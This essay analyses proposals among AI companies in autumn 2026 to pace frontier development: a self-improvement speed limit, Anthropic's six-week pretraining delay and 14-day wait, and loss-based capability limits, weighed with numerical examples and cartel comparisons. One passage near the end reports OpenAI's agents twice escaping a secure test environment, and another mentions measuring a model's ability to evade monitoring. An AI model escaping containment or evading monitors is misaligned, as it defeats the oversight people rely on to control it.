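Amodei's hardest proposal is a worldwide limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In his essay, quoted by ABC News, he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the potential destruction but left each side with a deterrent.

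To test the claim with invented numbers, suppose the United States is ahead by 12 months of progress at the old pace. "Extremely fast" means four times that pace, and "somewhat fast" means twice that pace.

| What happens over six months | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| Both countries race at four times the old pace | 12 months |
| Both slow to twice the old pace | 12 months |
| The United States races, but China can only manage twice the old pace | 24 months |
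| The United States slows, but China races at four times | None |
| Both agree to slow, China cheats for three months, then both race | 6 months |

Amodei is right if both countries could race equally fast and both keep the agreement, because the United States would lead by 12 months whether they raced or slowed down. If the United States alone could go extremely fast, it would give up the chance to double its lead by slowing down. A government that wanted dominance would consider that a large sacrifice, but one that only wanted to stay ahead might not mind.

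Cheating is a bigger problem, and it gets worse as the limit becomes more useful. If AI could improve at ten times the old pace, limiting it to twice that pace would do far more for safety. But a rival that secretly raced for three months would then turn the 12-month American lead into a 12-month deficit. The comparison with missiles fails here because a few hidden missiles don't help a country build better ones. A limit on self-improving AI therefore needs much faster detection of cheating than the missile treaties did.

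### November 30: a delay and a waiting period

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's second essay, which proposes a law with five elements, including evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent fully autonomous self-improvement, and pacing. The essay also announces two steps Anthropic will take without waiting for a law.

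#### The delayed training run

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

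Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. If training algorithms now improve twice as fast as the old rate of 2.5-fold a year, a run that would have taken 13 weeks if started in November would take only about 10.5 weeks if started six weeks later. The model would then be finished three and a half weeks late instead of six. Even if Anthropic lost a full six weeks every year, its 1.9-fold speed-up would still be about 1.7-fold.

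Rivals can't easily confirm even this much. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the computing power for the next stage of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to tell the difference.

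ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. They might have risen for other reasons, or investors might have welcomed a slowdown they expected rivals to join. Either way, the rise is no sign that investors were alarmed or thought Anthropic had given up much.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei calls this an experiment and suggests that a law should start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

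Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, was scathing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He considers that calculation generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait.

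Research doesn't stop during the wait, because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the previous one did, waiting W days to use it delays progress by only W(1 − 1/k) days.

| New model's effect on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
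| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each of the six generations doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's promise would add 42 days of delay in total, while a 90-day wait would add 270. Häggström is right that the promise is very small. One advantage is that the wait sets a company back most when self-improvement is fastest and therefore most dangerous, though that is also when the company would be most tempted to skip it. At present, a company would gain only a few days by breaking the promise, so keeping it takes little self-restraint.

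Häggström objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait alone. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should delay it unconditionally. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the refusal with rough probabilities. He supposes that fast development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the chance of a good outcome would be 60%. If it stayed in the race with an even chance of winning, the chance would be 70%.

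That advantage disappears if Anthropic's presence in the race makes everyone hurry and lowers each of its two figures by ten points. Mowshowitz thinks something like this is happening. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that rivals copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that leading also makes them race faster, and Amodei admits that it speeds up the field. The main question is how much the other companies would slow down if Anthropic stopped, and nothing that happened in 2026 allows a good estimate of that.

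### Limits on capability, and how to measure them

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also praise competition for preventing a concentration of power. Such a limit would restrain competition, but it could also prevent concentration, since nobody can gain a decisive advantage through AI while everyone stays below the capability level needed for one.

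If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, but if everyone has to stop at the same capability level, followers catch up while the leader waits. For example, a leader that reaches the limit three months before its followers and needs four months to build the required safeguards will have lost its whole lead by the time it moves on. Leaders should therefore find capability limits harder to accept than speed limits, and more tempting to break. Amodei's essay nevertheless also calls for capability limits, which would block training or deployment above certain thresholds unless safety had improved.

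The limit also has to be measurable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested earlier in November that companies use pretraining loss, together with other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text on average, so a lower number is better. For tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

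loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e^loss, so this is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers would promise not to go beyond a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

OpenAI published its loss figures with the proposal, although Pachocki recognized that they would help competitors judge its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making a real sacrifice. On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded "in kind" with Anthropic's figures. This was the clearest case of reciprocity in the period. The two companies exchanged figures, as the members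 of the citric acid cartel had, and each gave up a secret that the other could use.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the objections. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have hit the limit first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A developer could also easily alter its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

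Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this result applied to the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, especially if companies redirected their efforts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could get around the limit by using the waiting time to look for better training methods.

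Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well but one divides it into 20% more tokens, that model will have a loss of 0.67 when the other has 0.8, and will already appear to be past Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same text.

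A naive limit would therefore stop Anthropic earlier than OpenAI, and it was Anthropic that criticized the measure. The criticisms are still good, and Kaplan proposed additional measures instead of rejecting limits. These would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But companies with different strengths will often prefer different measures, and cartels had the same trouble agreeing on new quotas.

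### Releases and spending since September

Companies kept announcing new models in the autumn. Meta announced *Muse Wonder* in October, and in November Anthropic announced two more in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. By then Artificial Analysis was testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name matches that of the model OpenAI had worried about in August.

These releases weren't defection, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or progress. They also don't show how fast the companies were working after September 12, because a model released in November could have been in use inside the company since July or August if its release was delayed as long as Mythos Preview's.

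The signs from training are mixed. In late September, OpenAI paused for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. RogerDearnaley reads the second essay to mean that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But METR's autumn measurements of Anthropic's progress and of time horizons across the industry showed no slowdown.

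Anthropic also raised $81 billion when it went public in November. It could spend the money on safety, serving customers or larger training runs. Total spending doesn't show how much goes to each, so the breakdown of computing power that Anthropic proposes to publish would be a much better way to tell whether a company was holding back.

### What three months can show

The four companies could have behaved this way with or without a secret agreement to slow down. All of them had just seen AI agents attack real systems, and all faced voters and legislators who wanted something done before the November elections. Companies that share the same fears can make similar statements on the same day without any understanding that one of them would lose the others' cooperation if it broke its word. Showing that they had an agreement would take evidence of its terms, or of a company holding back because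 it expected the others to.

Even if there was an agreement, three months is too short to show that it is durable. In the earlier example, one kind of cartel had a 5% chance of collapsing each year and the other had a 50% chance. The first kind has a 99% chance of surviving three months, and the second has an 84% chance. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should, after three months without a collapse, think it only 54% likely that this was the durable kind.

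Waiting won't by itself reveal whether AI companies would still show restraint if they had a chance at dominance. As far as outsiders can tell, no company had that chance in autumn 2026, so a loyal company and one that planned to defect at the last moment would both have kept their small promises. Afterimage, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expects Amodei not to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust and gain very little. Afterimage thinks he might be tempted only in the last few months before superintelligence.

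A better test would be whether a company gives up something large when it could get away with keeping it. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. If a rival pulled ahead by then and evaluators confirmed that Anthropic was still waiting, that would be more informative than anything the companies said in September.
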